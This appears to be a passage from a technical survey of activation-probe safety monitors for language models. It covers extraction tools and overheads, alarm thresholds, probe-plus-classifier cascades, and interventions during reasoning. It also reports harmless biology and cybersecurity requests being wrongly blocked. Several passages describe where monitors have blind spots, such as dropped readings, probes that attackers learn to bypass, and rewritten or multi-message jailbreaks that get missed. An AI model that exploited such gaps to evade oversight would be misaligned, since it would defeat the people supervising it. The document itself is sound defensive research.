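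Batching mixes tokens from several users, so the monitor has to work out at every step which activations belong to whom. Suppose one step processes three prompt tokens from user A, the 501st token of user B's trace and the 20th token of user C's. Each layer works on a table of five unlabeled rows. In the next step, B may have finished and another user's token may occupy that row. An error in tracking the rows would assign one user's activations to another.

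Large models are also harder to monitor because engineers split them across GPUs. If each GPU holds some of the layers, no single GPU has all the activations. If each layer is divided across GPUs, each GPU has only pieces of some internal vectors, although every GPU ends up with the same residual stream.

Engines also save work by caching prefixes. When two requests start with the same text, such as a long system prompt, the engine reuses the stored keys and values for that text. It does not recompute the activations for those tokens, so a probe that needs them cannot read them. Spanioli and David (2026) switched off prefix caching in their throughput tests for *GATEWATCH*. An alternative is to save the probe's running state with the cached prefix. Prefix caching does not affect newly generated reasoning, which the model always has to compute.

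An engine's layers may not output what a probe's builder expects. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) reports that the Llama-type layers in vLLM, a widely used open-source engine, postpone the last addition to the residual stream until the next layer. A simple hook would therefore copy the MLP's output instead of the residual stream, and the probe would still produce scores, but they would be meaningless. Khatri's tool adds the MLP's output to the residual stream itself and includes a test that the result matches ordinary research code to within 0.1%.

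### How the tools get round this

vLLM Hook, a plug-in maintained largely at IBM, shows how much the design matters. Its original version copied activations through Python hooks and made the model wait for each copy. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Hook v1*, describe a new version that by default records the copying as part of the execution graph, with a fixed buffer for each layer. They call the remaining slowdown during generation small. A configuration file lists the layers and token positions to read, and the plug-in can also steer the model.

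vLLM-Lens is an open-source plug-in for research on very large models. It uses vLLM's own records of where each request starts and ends in the batch to cut out the right rows, then compresses the activations and keeps them in main memory until the request finishes. When several GPUs hold the same residual stream, only one of them makes the copy. Its developers have run it on models with up to a trillion parameters, split across several machines. On a single GPU, they measured a slowdown of about 20% when reading one layer of a 30-billion-parameter model at every token.

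DMI, the system that Yu and colleagues built, is designed to copy many activations without making the model wait. It works in four steps:

1. The builder adds a reading point to the model's code, which takes two lines. The reading point becomes an ordinary GPU operation, so the engine can record it in the graph.
2. When the model reaches that point, the GPU copies the activation into a ring buffer, a reserved block of its own memory that it reuses in a loop.
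3. A separate process on the CPU watches for finished copies and moves them to main memory in batches while the model continues.
4. The CPU then matches each copy with its request and token positions, and can save it to a database.

Each GPU runs its own copy of DMI and labels what it reads, so the GPUs do not have to coordinate. On a 14-billion-parameter model split across GPUs, the overhead was 1.7 to 3.3%. The ring buffer uses memory that the engine could otherwise use for requests. With a 2 GB buffer and compilation switched on, an 80 GB H100 could process 116 requests at once instead of 124.

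Saving the activations to disk lengthened a test run by 4.9%, but that run handled only about 1,000 tokens per second on a 4-billion-parameter model. Saving the 13 GB per second of the 70-billion-parameter example to disk would be much harder.

Undercurrent focuses more on acting on the readings. The user writes a short specification of which activations to read and which probe receives them, and the probe can then stop a request. The vLLM version is still experimental. It works only with compiled graphs switched off, and Khatri has validated it only with the model running in a single process. It also copies each activation to the CPU before scoring it, so it does not yet benefit from GPU scoring.

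### Blocking and asynchronous probes

A blocking probe makes the model wait for its score before generating the next token, while an asynchronous probe takes activations from a queue and scores them as the model keeps generating.

Khatri gives the delay that blocking probes add to each step as

$$\Delta \approx \sum_{e} m_e\,(t_c + t_{p,e})$$

The delay at each reading point depends on how many activations are read per step and how long each takes to copy and score. A small neural-network probe took about 0.16 milliseconds per activation on a laptop CPU, so eight of them added 1.28 milliseconds per token. GPT-2 took 47 milliseconds per token on the same laptop, so the probes added 2.7%. If a GPU needed only 7 milliseconds per token, the same delay would add 18%. Eighty probes would add 12.8 milliseconds and nearly triple the time per token on that GPU.

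Blocking causes even more delay when many users share a batch, because vLLM cannot hold back one request while the others continue. A slow probe on one user's request therefore delays everyone in the batch. Undercurrent lets the operator set a time limit and choose whether the request continues or stops when the limit passes. Even a blocking probe cannot stop a vLLM request immediately, because the engine has already scheduled the current step, so at least one more token usually appears.

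An asynchronous probe will usually be fast enough to monitor long reasoning, since a delay of a few tokens matters little in a trace of 20,000 tokens. The exception is when the next token could complete an irreversible action, such as a tool call.

An asynchronous probe that is too slow eventually fills its queue. Khatri tested this with a queue of four activations and a probe that took 100 milliseconds per activation, about twice as long as GPT-2 needed to generate a token.

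| When the queue is full | Activations scored | Activations lost | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No probe | – | – | 21.3 |
| Drop the oldest | 479 | 529 | 20.6 |
| Drop the newest | 503 | 505 | 19.7 |
| Make the model wait | 1,008 | 0 | 9.9 |

Dropping activations kept the model at about its normal speed but lost half the data, while making the model wait kept all the data but halved its speed. Lost readings weaken a safety monitor because a brief signal may fall in a gap, and gaps are most likely when the system is busiest. If a probe can't keep up, reading fewer tokens on a fixed schedule is better. Reading one token from each 50-token step would cut the data rate from 13 GB per second to 0.26 GB per second, though single-token scores vary a lot.

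The same choice arises with DMI when the link to main memory is full. By default, DMI keeps every reading and slows the model down. It can instead skip some requests entirely and keep complete readings for the rest. Yu and colleagues deliberately overloaded it by processing prompts with all 325 reading points on, including the bulky attention patterns. The run took roughly 6.7 to 8.3 times as long as normal, and a larger buffer only delayed the slowdown. In a related test, skipping some requests reduced the extra time from 692% to 56%.

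### Measured overheads

The next two tables separate prompt processing from generation because the same method can perform very differently in each. ProjectDMX's *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction* compares DMI with the extraction option built into vLLM. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for a linear probe that predicts whether a model needs a tool to complete a task. "Hidden states" here means the residual stream as it leaves each layer.

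**Prompt processing**

| Method | Model and hardware | What it reads | Cost | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the last prompt token | Llama 3.3, 70B | All 80 layers and the starting vector | 0.69 ms per prompt | Sun and colleagues |
| DMI | Qwen3, 4B, one A100, batch of 32 | Hidden states, attention, MLPs and more | 2.7% fewer tokens per second | ProjectDMX |
| vLLM's own extraction | Same | Hidden states only | 41.7% fewer tokens per second | ProjectDMX |
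| DMI | Qwen3, 1.7B, RTX 4090, batch of 64 | Hidden states, 28 layers | Step takes 1.4% longer | Yu and colleagues |
| Hugging Face's built-in option | Same | Same | Step takes 106% longer | Yu and colleagues |
| PyTorch hooks | Same | Same | Step takes 114% longer | Yu and colleagues |

**Token-by-token generation**

| Method | Model and hardware | What it reads | Cost | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
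| DMI | Qwen3, 1.7B, RTX 4090, batch of 64 | Hidden states, 28 layers | Step takes 5.1% longer | Yu and colleagues |
| Hugging Face's built-in option | Same | Same | Step takes 11% longer | Yu and colleagues |
| PyTorch hooks | Same | Same | Step takes 117% longer | Yu and colleagues |
| DMI in vLLM | Llama 3.1, 8B, H100 | Hidden states, 32 layers | 7.3 ms per token instead of 7.0 | Yu and colleagues |
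| vLLM Hook, original version | Three models of 4B to 14B, H100 | Hidden states, 32 to 40 layers | 5 to 8 times the normal time per token | Yu and colleagues |
| Undercurrent, blocking neural-network probes | GPT-2, 124M, laptop CPU | 8 of 12 layers | 1.28 ms per token | Khatri |

The only figure in these tables for a 70-billion-parameter model is 0.69 milliseconds, the time Sun and colleagues' probe takes to run once, on the last token of the prompt, before the model starts to write. They put normal generation at 5 to 50 milliseconds per token, so running the probe for the same time at every token would add between 1.4% and 14% to generation time.

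Most of the overhead is probably the fixed time it takes to collect the activations and start the probe. The 70-billion-parameter model gives the probe eleven times as many numbers as the smallest model tested, yet the overhead is less than twice as large (0.69 against 0.38 milliseconds), so the arithmetic can't be what takes the time. A monitor that scores many users' tokens together would spend that fixed time once per batch.

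ProjectDMX's comparison also depends on the batch size. With one request at a time, DMI processed 14.0% fewer prompt tokens per second and vLLM's own extraction processed 20.4% fewer. The gap between the two was much larger at a batch size of 32. The test did not include the overhead of saving the data.

DMI's developers produced both sets of DMI figures and ran the competing tools. They tested the original version of vLLM Hook, so their result is little evidence about the new one. Khatri's measurements aren't enough to determine Undercurrent's overhead in production. Every test with a normally fast probe ran within 7% of the speed without Undercurrent, and some ran faster than without it, so random variation hid any real effect. Khatri makes no claim about overhead on GPUs.

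In full runs covering both phases, Yu and colleagues measured an overhead of 1.0 to 3.3% for DMI when it read the hidden states of every layer on an H100. With seven reading points per layer, DMI's overhead was 0.4 to 6.8%, compared with 34 to 60% for PyTorch hooks. The most encouraging figure remains the 0.6% loss that Alfano and colleagues measured with the probe on its own graphics processor.

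### Running a thousand probes at once

A service might want separate probes for many kinds of misuse, and perhaps several versions of each. Spanioli and David tested 1,000 probes at once in vLLM, using the 42-layer, 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on one A100. Their own method, GateWatch, replaces the usual weighted sum with a short logical rule about sparse autoencoder features. For example, a spam rule might require that a feature for promotional offers has been active at some point and that a feature for personal names is inactive at the last token. GateWatch computes only the features its rules use and stores a few bits per feature for each request.

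The table shows the results when every kind of probe could use all 42 layers and combine information across tokens. Throughput and cache space are percentages of vLLM's values without probes.

| 1,000 probes of this kind | Weights | Memory per request | Throughput | Cache space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, storing average activations | 287 MiB | 588 KiB | 85.1% | 76.5% |
| Linear, scoring each layer as it runs | 287 MiB | 3.9 KiB | 95.8% | 99.3% |
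| Small neural networks | 4,594 MiB | 588 KiB | 81.3% | 68.5% |
| Selected autoencoder features | 1,541 MiB | 439 KiB | 66.1% | 72.2% |
| GateWatch | 27 MiB | 0.98 KiB | 97.1% | 99.8% |

The two linear rows use the same probes and give the same scores, apart from rounding. For a linear probe, the score of the average activation equals the average of the scores:

$$w \cdot \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t\right) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w \cdot h_t$$

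The monitor can therefore store one running number per probe instead of an average vector for each of the 42 layers. This cuts the memory per request by a factor of 150 and recovers most of the lost speed. A neural network applied to the average activation cannot use this shortcut, because its score is not a plain weighted sum.

GateWatch adds the least overhead of any method in the table, but it loses some accuracy. On 24 text classification tasks, its rules averaged 80.5% accuracy, compared with 83.8% for the best ordinary probes, which read only one layer at the last token. When GateWatch was restricted in the same way, its accuracy fell to 74.0%. The tasks included spam and film reviews, but none involved monitoring reasoning. Many of the probes in the speed test also had random weights or features, so the test can measure their speed but not how well they detect anything.

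GateWatch is useful when someone needs to read the rule behind an alarm or has very little spare memory. For most other purposes, linear probes are more useful, since 1,000 of them reading every layer reduced throughput by only about 4%. Under live traffic at eight requests per second, the probes lengthened the slowest 1% of token times by 8.4%, compared with 5.5% for GateWatch and 23.7% for the neural networks. On the 70-billion-parameter model, 1,000 probes on all 80 layers would need 1.3 billion operations per token, about 0.9% of the model's own computation, and 1.3 GB for their weights.

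### The cost of building a probe

Fitting a linear probe takes little time or memory when each example supplies only one token's activations. Sun and colleagues trained theirs on 900 tasks in seconds on a CPU, although each example contained up to 663,552 numbers. All the activations for the largest model would fit in 1.2 GB. Khatri trained a probe to detect toxic comments on 2,000 examples in about four minutes on a laptop, and almost all of that time was spent running GPT-2 to collect the activations.

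Training on every token requires more storage. For the 70-billion-parameter model, 3,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens would produce 49 GB of activations at one layer and 3.9 terabytes at all 80. The researchers who built the Gemini probes recommend saving the activations to disk when a probe reads a single layer, because this lets them try many designs on small machines without rerunning the language model. They note that Cunningham and colleagues instead recommend recomputing the activations during training. The recommendations probably differ because Cunningham and colleagues' probes read several layers.

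In the Gemini work, the 22-fold cost of training on long prompts came from the volume of activations. At a width of 8,192, one prompt of 900,000 tokens would produce nearly 15 GB at a single layer. The activations for the full training set did not fit in the accelerators' memory, so they had to be reloaded on every pass through the data. A custom loading system improved hardware use about fivefold, but moving the data was still the bottleneck. The team also compared many designs and trained each from 100 random starting points, which multiplied the cost and helps to explain why it trained mostly on short prompts.

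Reasoning traces fall between these extremes. At one layer, 1,000 traces of 20,000 tokens produce 328 GB of activations. Keeping only the last token of each 50-token step would reduce this to 6.6 GB.

Producing good labels can take far more compute than the fitting. Chan and colleagues' method cuts the reasoning after each step, so a trace with 400 steps needs 400 answers. If each answer has 500 tokens, the model has to write 200,000 tokens to label a 20,000-token trace. At 10,000 tokens per second, labelling 1,000 traces would take five and a half hours. Generating 50 continuations from each cut, as Ivanova and colleagues did, would take more than eleven days. Labelling every tenth step would reduce that to just over one day, and neighbouring steps probably have similar labels anyway.

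## Setting alarm thresholds and sending doubtful cases to a second check

A probe that checks every reasoning step has many chances to be wrong about the same trace. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps, and a harmless trace has 400 steps. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - (1-p)^n = 1 - 0.99^{400} \approx 98\%$$

where $p$ is the false-positive rate per step and $n$ the number of steps. Nearly every harmless trace would set off the alarm. To keep the rate for whole traces at 1%, the probe could flag only about 0.0025% of harmless steps, or one in 40,000.

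Real steps are correlated, as neighbouring tokens are. For example, a harmless trace about explosives in mining may look suspicious from start to finish. Correlation usually helps, because the false alarms are concentrated in fewer traces. In 1,000 harmless traces of 400 steps, a 1% false alarm rate per step means 4,000 false alarms. They could all come from ten traces in which the probe flags every step, so that only 1% of traces raise an alarm. They could also be spread evenly, with four in each trace, so that every trace raises an alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the bounds for traces of $n$ steps with a false alarm rate of $p$ per step. The rate per trace is at least $p$ and at most $np$, or 100% if $np$ is larger. An operator therefore can't work out from the rate per step alone how many traces the monitor will flag.

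### Setting the threshold on whole traces

The solution is to count false alarms per trace from the start:

1. Collect harmless traces like those the monitor will see in use, with only one per task.
2. Run the monitor over each trace exactly as it will run in use, and record the highest score.
3. Set the threshold so that only an acceptable share of these scores exceed it.
4. Check the result on new harmless traces.

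Setting the threshold from the highest score in each trace requires no assumption about how steps are correlated, because those scores already reflect the correlation, but it does require enough traces. With 1,000 harmless traces and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, an operator might choose a threshold that ten traces exceed, but the true false-alarm rate could easily be higher than 1%. By Gao's method, an operator who wants 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 1% can leave only four traces above the threshold.

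With too few traces, even the highest score is too low a threshold. If the threshold is the highest score among $m$ independent harmless traces, 95% confidence in a false-positive rate of at most $\alpha$ requires

$$(1-\alpha)^m \le 0.05$$

Calibrating a threshold requires 59 independent harmless traces for a false-alarm rate of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Several steps from one trace, or several attempts at one task, do not count as independent. Gao's test with a web-browsing agent had only 23 independent harmless cases for calibration. Even a 10% rate requires 29, so Gao's procedure set no threshold.

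Gao's other tests show that a high AUROC is a poor guide to how well a monitor performs under a strict limit on false alarms. The first two monitors in the table combine activations with features of the text, and the third uses activations only.

| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Caught with a 5% limit | Caught with a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a request is high-stakes | 95.7% | 64% | 74% |
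| Whether the model will refuse | 93.5% | 72% | 78% |
| Whether an agent will carry out instructions planted in a tool's output | 92.2% | 0% | 11% |

Some of the shortfall comes from limited calibration data. For high-stakes requests, Gao had only 69 harmless examples, so the highest score among them had to serve as the 5% threshold. In the test, that threshold flagged only 0.7% of harmless requests, so a larger sample would probably have allowed a lower threshold and caught more high-stakes requests. The activations still helped, since a monitor using only the text caught fewer of these requests, 38% at the 5% limit.

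In the agent test, Gao's main activation monitor, which read only the last token, flagged 18.7% of harmless cases, although its threshold was meant to flag at most 10%. The calibration cases evidently differed from the test cases, and no confidence calculation protects against such a mismatch.

Two other monitors, neither of them a standard activation probe, had similar trouble. *ConfGuard* (2026) reports that its monitor, which checks AI agents that plan machine maintenance, missed its false-alarm target when calibrated on short time windows but met it when calibrated on whole trajectories. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a monitor that adds up a signal over a reasoning trace to detect when the reasoning is going wrong. Before calibration, it fired on 93 to 95% of traces. Calibration on healthy traces lowered the false-alarm rate to about 20%,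 still four times the intended 5%. The calibration used the signal's overall distribution, which ignores how each value depends on earlier ones.

### When harm is rare, most alarms are false

Even a false-positive rate of 1% per trace can be far too high. Suppose a service handles a million traces, 100 of them harmful, and the monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones. It catches 90 and also flags 1% of the other 999,900, or about 10,000 harmless traces. The share of alarms that are correct is

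$$\frac{90}{90 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.9\%$$

Blocking every flagged trace would turn away 111 harmless requests for each harmful one. Having a person review each alarm for five minutes instead would take about 840 hours.

| False-positive rate per trace | Harmless traces flagged | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 47% |

The table assumes that the monitor still catches 90 harmful traces at the lower rates, but a stricter threshold would normally catch fewer. In McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a false-positive rate of 1%, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. According to the paper, neither probes nor most of the other monitors could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

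### How a cascade works

A cascade lets a cheap monitor keep a fairly high false-positive rate by giving doubtful cases a second check. The usual design has a probe that scores everything, a language model that reads the doubtful cases, and two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$:

$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{allow} & \text{if } s \le \tau_1 \\ \text{use the language model's verdict} & \text{if } \tau_1 < s < \tau_2 \\ \text{flag} & \text{if } s \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

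With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.95, a trace that scores 0.05 passes, one that scores 0.98 raises an alarm immediately, and one that scores 0.6 goes to the language model. An operator who doesn't want the probe to block anyone by itself can remove the upper threshold and send every trace that scores above $\tau_1$ to the second check.

In the example with a million traces, the probe would send 90 harmful traces and about 10,000 harmless ones to the language model. Suppose the language model also catches 90% of the harmful traces it reads and flags 1% of the harmless ones. That leaves 81 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so 45% of alarms are correct, compared with 0.9% for the probe alone. The language model has the same error rates as the probe, but its alarms are more reliable because about one in 112 of the traces it reads is harmful, compared with one in 10,000 originally.

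This calculation assumes that the two monitors make unrelated errors. If the same alarming words trigger both, the second check will clear fewer of the false alarms. The cascade also misses nine harmful traces that the probe had caught, and it cannot recover the ten that the probe missed. The lower threshold therefore has to be set so that very few harmful traces pass, even if that sends many harmless ones to the second check.

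The average cost per case is

$$C = C_{\text{probe}} + f \cdot C_{\text{second}}$$

where $f$ is the share of cases that reach the second check. Since the probe's own computation costs almost nothing, sending on 5% of cases costs about 5% as much as having the language model read everything. For long reasoning, $f$ has to be the share of traces, not steps. If 1% of steps triggered a second check, independently of each other, 98% of 400-step traces would need one and the cascade would save almost nothing.

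### The first tests, in 2025

In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and other Anthropic researchers trained monitors to detect prompts seeking help with biological weapons (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*). On its own, a linear probe did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model. As the first stage of a cascade, followed by a classifier based on the largest model, the probe cut computation more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance.

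Some cascades did slightly better than the large classifier alone. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think this is because the two stages made different errors, so the probe removed many prompts that the large classifier would have wrongly flagged. They warn that the advantage might not hold against an attacker who learns to get past the probe, since the large classifier would never see those prompts. They did not test the system against attacks aimed at it.

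McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on one layer of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to recognise requests where a bad answer could cause serious harm, such as some medical questions. The training data were synthetic, but the probes' average AUROC on six other datasets was above 91%. Medium-sized language-model monitors performed similarly but used about a million times as much computation. This comparison leaves out the computation needed to extract the activations.

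The cascade sent the cases with probe scores closest to the median to a language model, then averaged the two monitors' scores for those cases. With a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model as the second stage, the cascade matched that model's accuracy while using it on only 40% of cases. The cascade came close to the best monitor, a prompted 70-billion-parameter model, with a fraction of the compute.

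Sending the cases that score near the median to a second check would not work for a rare kind of harm. Half of the test cases were high-stakes, so the median score fell between those cases and the rest. If only one trace in 10,000 is harmful, almost all the traces near the median are plainly harmless, and the highest-scoring traces should get the second check instead.

A second check is useful because the probe makes some mistakes that a capable language model should easily catch. For example, the probe classified a question about taking a food delivery out through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but changed its classification when the researchers removed the word "emergency".

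### Google DeepMind's comparison with Gemini

In January 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* compared probes with three Gemini models prompted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The table shows the rolling-window attention probe, which the researchers selected for further tests.

| | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
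| Weighted test error | 2.64% | 2.04% | 2.21% | 3.71% |
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless cybersecurity prompts flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% | 6.7% | 25.5% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% | 16.0% | 11.4% |
| Attacks over several messages missed | 26.3% | 13.5% | 20.9% | 27.4% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 42.5% | 20.7% | 33.9% | 41.8% |

The probe cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models. Its weighted error was somewhat higher than Flash's and Pro's but lower than Flash Lite's. It missed about twice as many multi-message and rewritten attacks as Flash did, but flagged half as many harmless cybersecurity prompts.

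The weighted error counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as much as a missed attack, and a false alarm on a harmless cybersecurity prompt less than half as much, so it is not the share of prompts that a monitor gets wrong. The ranking of the monitors depends partly on these weights. When the researchers cut the weight on missed attacks to one fifth of its original value, the probe had the lowest error, at 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Gemini Pro and 1.32% for Gemini Flash. The probe's threshold could be adjusted to the new weights, while the Gemini models' verdicts stayed the same. The probe reached 0.88% by missing many more attacks, including 70% of the rewritten ones.

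Combining the probe with Flash in a cascade gave a lower error than either alone when about 8% of prompts went to Flash. An appendix lists that share as about 3% for the same cascade, so the exact saving is unclear. Elsewhere the paper reports that a cascade can beat Flash at about one fiftieth of its cost.

To choose the two thresholds, the researchers started by sending every prompt to Flash. They then returned prompts to the probe from both ends of its score range, at each step choosing the change that added the least error per Flash call avoided. The resulting range of doubtful scores need not be centred on the probe's usual threshold, which makes sense when false alarms and missed attacks are not equally harmful.

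The evidence that the cascade is more accurate than Flash is weak, because the 95% confidence intervals are wide and overlap at most points on the cost curve, and the researchers found the best point by trying thresholds on the test data. The cost saving is much more certain. All the tests were on prompts, so they don't show how often such a cascade would raise a false alarm during 400 steps of reasoning.

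### Anthropic's two-stage system for Claude

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++*, also from January 2026, covers the model's output as well as the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues run a linear probe on every exchange while Claude writes its answer. If the score passes a threshold, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained as a classifier reads the exchange. The final score combines both raw scores:

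$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The probe's score still counts after the second check. In tests on recorded jailbreaks, a probe combined with a small text classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than two text classifiers combined. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the text classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores were with each other. This suggests that adding a probe to a text monitor helps more than adding a second text monitor. Used alone, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, which is a good reason not to let it block anyone by itself.

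Anthropic ran the system for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, which normally means recording a system's decisions without enforcing them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. In a million exchanges, that would be about 55,000 second checks and 500 flags, so the second stage cleared more than 99% of what the probe sent it. If 100 of the million exchanges were harmful and the system caught them all, 400 of the 500 flags would be false alarms.

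Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, puts the extra compute at about 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first version. It also compares the 0.05% with a refusal rate of 0.38% for that version. The paper's own comparison gives a better idea of what the probe contributed:

| System | Compute, relative to the previous generation | Real traffic refused |
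|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, with separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in a cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and text classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Adding the probe cut the cascade's compute to about one-eighth, but the refusal rate was slightly lower without it. Most of the fall in the refusal rate from 0.38% had already happened in the previous generation, as tested here. Some of the earlier compute saving came from newer models and more efficient software rather than the cascade.

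The saving did not weaken protection in the tests. People spent over 1,700 hours trying to get past the final system and found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. Nobody found a method that worked on all eight target questions.

### What users lose

Read-only monitoring does not change the model's answers, so any loss comes from what the service does after an alarm, such as blocking a harmless request or delaying an answer until the second check finishes.

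If a model solves 80% of a set of harmless tasks and the monitor blocks 0.05% of them at random, the success rate falls by 0.04 percentage points, too little for most benchmarks to detect. But false alarms are concentrated in particular subjects. If the service blocked every prompt that Google DeepMind's selected probe flagged, a security specialist would have 6.7% of their harmless requests blocked, and an 80% success rate would fall to about 75%. A developer should therefore measure blocked requests separately for fields such as cybersecurity and biology, because an average over all traffic would not reveal losses concentrated in those fields.

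A cascade delays only the cases that need a second check. If the check takes two seconds and 5.5% of requests need one, the average delay is 0.11 seconds, but each of those requests waits the full two seconds. The service can avoid this delay by showing the answer while the check runs, at the risk of showing part of a harmful answer.

Anthropic's recent models show that wrongly blocked requests can be a problem. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, passed flagged biology questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz described the range of affected questions as sometimes comically broad. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false positives. The system continued to block work that could also help an attacker, such as virology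 and toxicology.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, says the classifiers will still block some harmless or borderline uses. They produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but trigger more readily than Claude Opus 5's. Anthropic chose this wider safety margin because the new model is better at cyberattacks. Vetted organisations can use Mythos, the same model with looser safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the November models.

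The September card's summary describes these safeguards as classifiers and does not specify whether they read activations, so the complaints about Fable 5 may have little to do with probes. Anthropic's January paper is more informative about activation monitors because it reports how often the probe and the whole system flagged real traffic.

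## Acting on the readings during generation, and the effect on accuracy

A service can respond to a high probe score while the model is still writing. Its options, roughly from least to most interference with how the model writes, are to stop the model, sample the current step again, generate several versions of the step and keep the best-scoring one, insert a prompt to reconsider, or steer the activations. Any of these can lower accuracy on ordinary tasks, but few studies measure by how much.

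### Stopping the reasoning

Stopping generation leaves the text written so far unchanged, but the rest is never written. If the probe detects harm, stopping affects harmless tasks only through false alarms. A probe can also save tokens by stopping the reasoning once the model has settled on an answer.

*Reasoning Theater* tested this on multiple-choice questions with the probes it had trained to predict the model's final answer. The probe gives a probability for each of the four options. When one of them passes a threshold, the reasoning ends and the probe's choice becomes the answer. Goodfire's summary of *Reasoning Theater* gives these results for a threshold of 95%:

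| Model | Questions | Tokens saved | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU-Redux (mostly recall) | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| GPT-OSS | MMLU-Redux | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-OSS | GPQA-Diamond | 26.1% | 98.2% |

The last column shows accuracy as a share of the model's normal accuracy, which makes the loss look smaller than it is. If a model normally answers 90% of questions correctly, keeping 96.7% of that accuracy leaves 87%, so it gives 30% more wrong answers. The 100.8% is about one extra correct answer among 157 test questions. With a threshold of 80%, DeepSeek-R1 used half as many tokens on GPQA-Diamond and kept 97% of its accuracy.

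Stopping the reasoning based on a probe seems to work better than using a fixed rule. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) stopped the reasoning when a probe indicated that the model had reached its final answer. Stopping at a fixed point lost more accuracy than this on every dataset unlike the training data. The gap was largest on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition whose problems produce long traces.

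A model can settle on a wrong answer that further reasoning would correct. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, let a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model work on 387 mathematics questions until it gave the same answer at four paragraph breaks in a row. Returning that answer scored 13.7 percentage points lower than letting the model continue. Ending the reasoning there and letting the model write its own answer scored 3.9 points lower. This result doesn't contradict *Reasoning Theater*, because the model was small and the stopping rule used repeated answers instead of a calibrated probe. But a developer can't assume that the savings measured on a 671-billion-parameter model will come with as little loss of accuracy on another model.

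### Resampling a step and choosing among candidates

Resampling discards a flagged step and has the model generate a new one from the same point. The service can also generate several candidates for every step and keep the one with the best score. Both methods work only if the model produces acceptable steps reasonably often. If 20% of the steps it generates are acceptable, five independent samples include at least one acceptable step 67% of the time. If 0.1% are acceptable, twenty samples include one only 2% of the time.

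In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) used a probe to choose among candidate sentences. To train it, they cut the reasoning after each sentence, as Chan and colleagues did, but sampled ten continuations from each cut and trained the probe to predict how often a given behaviour followed. A probe trained only on final answers was much worse at predicting behaviour from the early reasoning, so a detector for harmful answers may be poor at choosing between reasoning steps.

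The results varied a lot. On questions where the user was in the wrong, selection cut how often an 8-billion-parameter Llama-based model sided with the user from 69.7% to 13.8%. For Qwen3-14B, selection only reduced the share of planted instructions that the model followed from 79.3% to 72.7%.

On the Llama-based model, selection changed behaviour about as much as steering did, with less damage to the text. Steering raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is, in 9 of 12 settings, compared with one for selection. Kortukov and colleagues measured perplexity and whether answers followed the required format, but not accuracy on ordinary tasks. Selection also multiplies the number of tokens the model generates by roughly the number of candidates.

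Sampling several next steps and choosing the safest can fail completely when the prompt contains a jailbreak. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*, tested this on models that read images as well as text, sampling up to 20 next steps. Even the best candidates stayed below the safety threshold on average. When the researchers first inserted the words "Wait, think safely", two samples were enough to reach it.

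### Prompting the model to reconsider

Ghosal and colleagues built this phrase into a method called SafeThink, which inserts it only when a reasoning step scores as unsafe. On one set of jailbreaks, the attack success rate against the R1-Onevision model fell from 69.07% to 5.65%. Accuracy on MathVista, a benchmark of mathematics questions with images, went from 65.20% to 65.00%. Intervening in the first one to three steps was usually enough. A reward model that reads text scored the steps. The study didn't test a probe, but a probe's score could be used instead.

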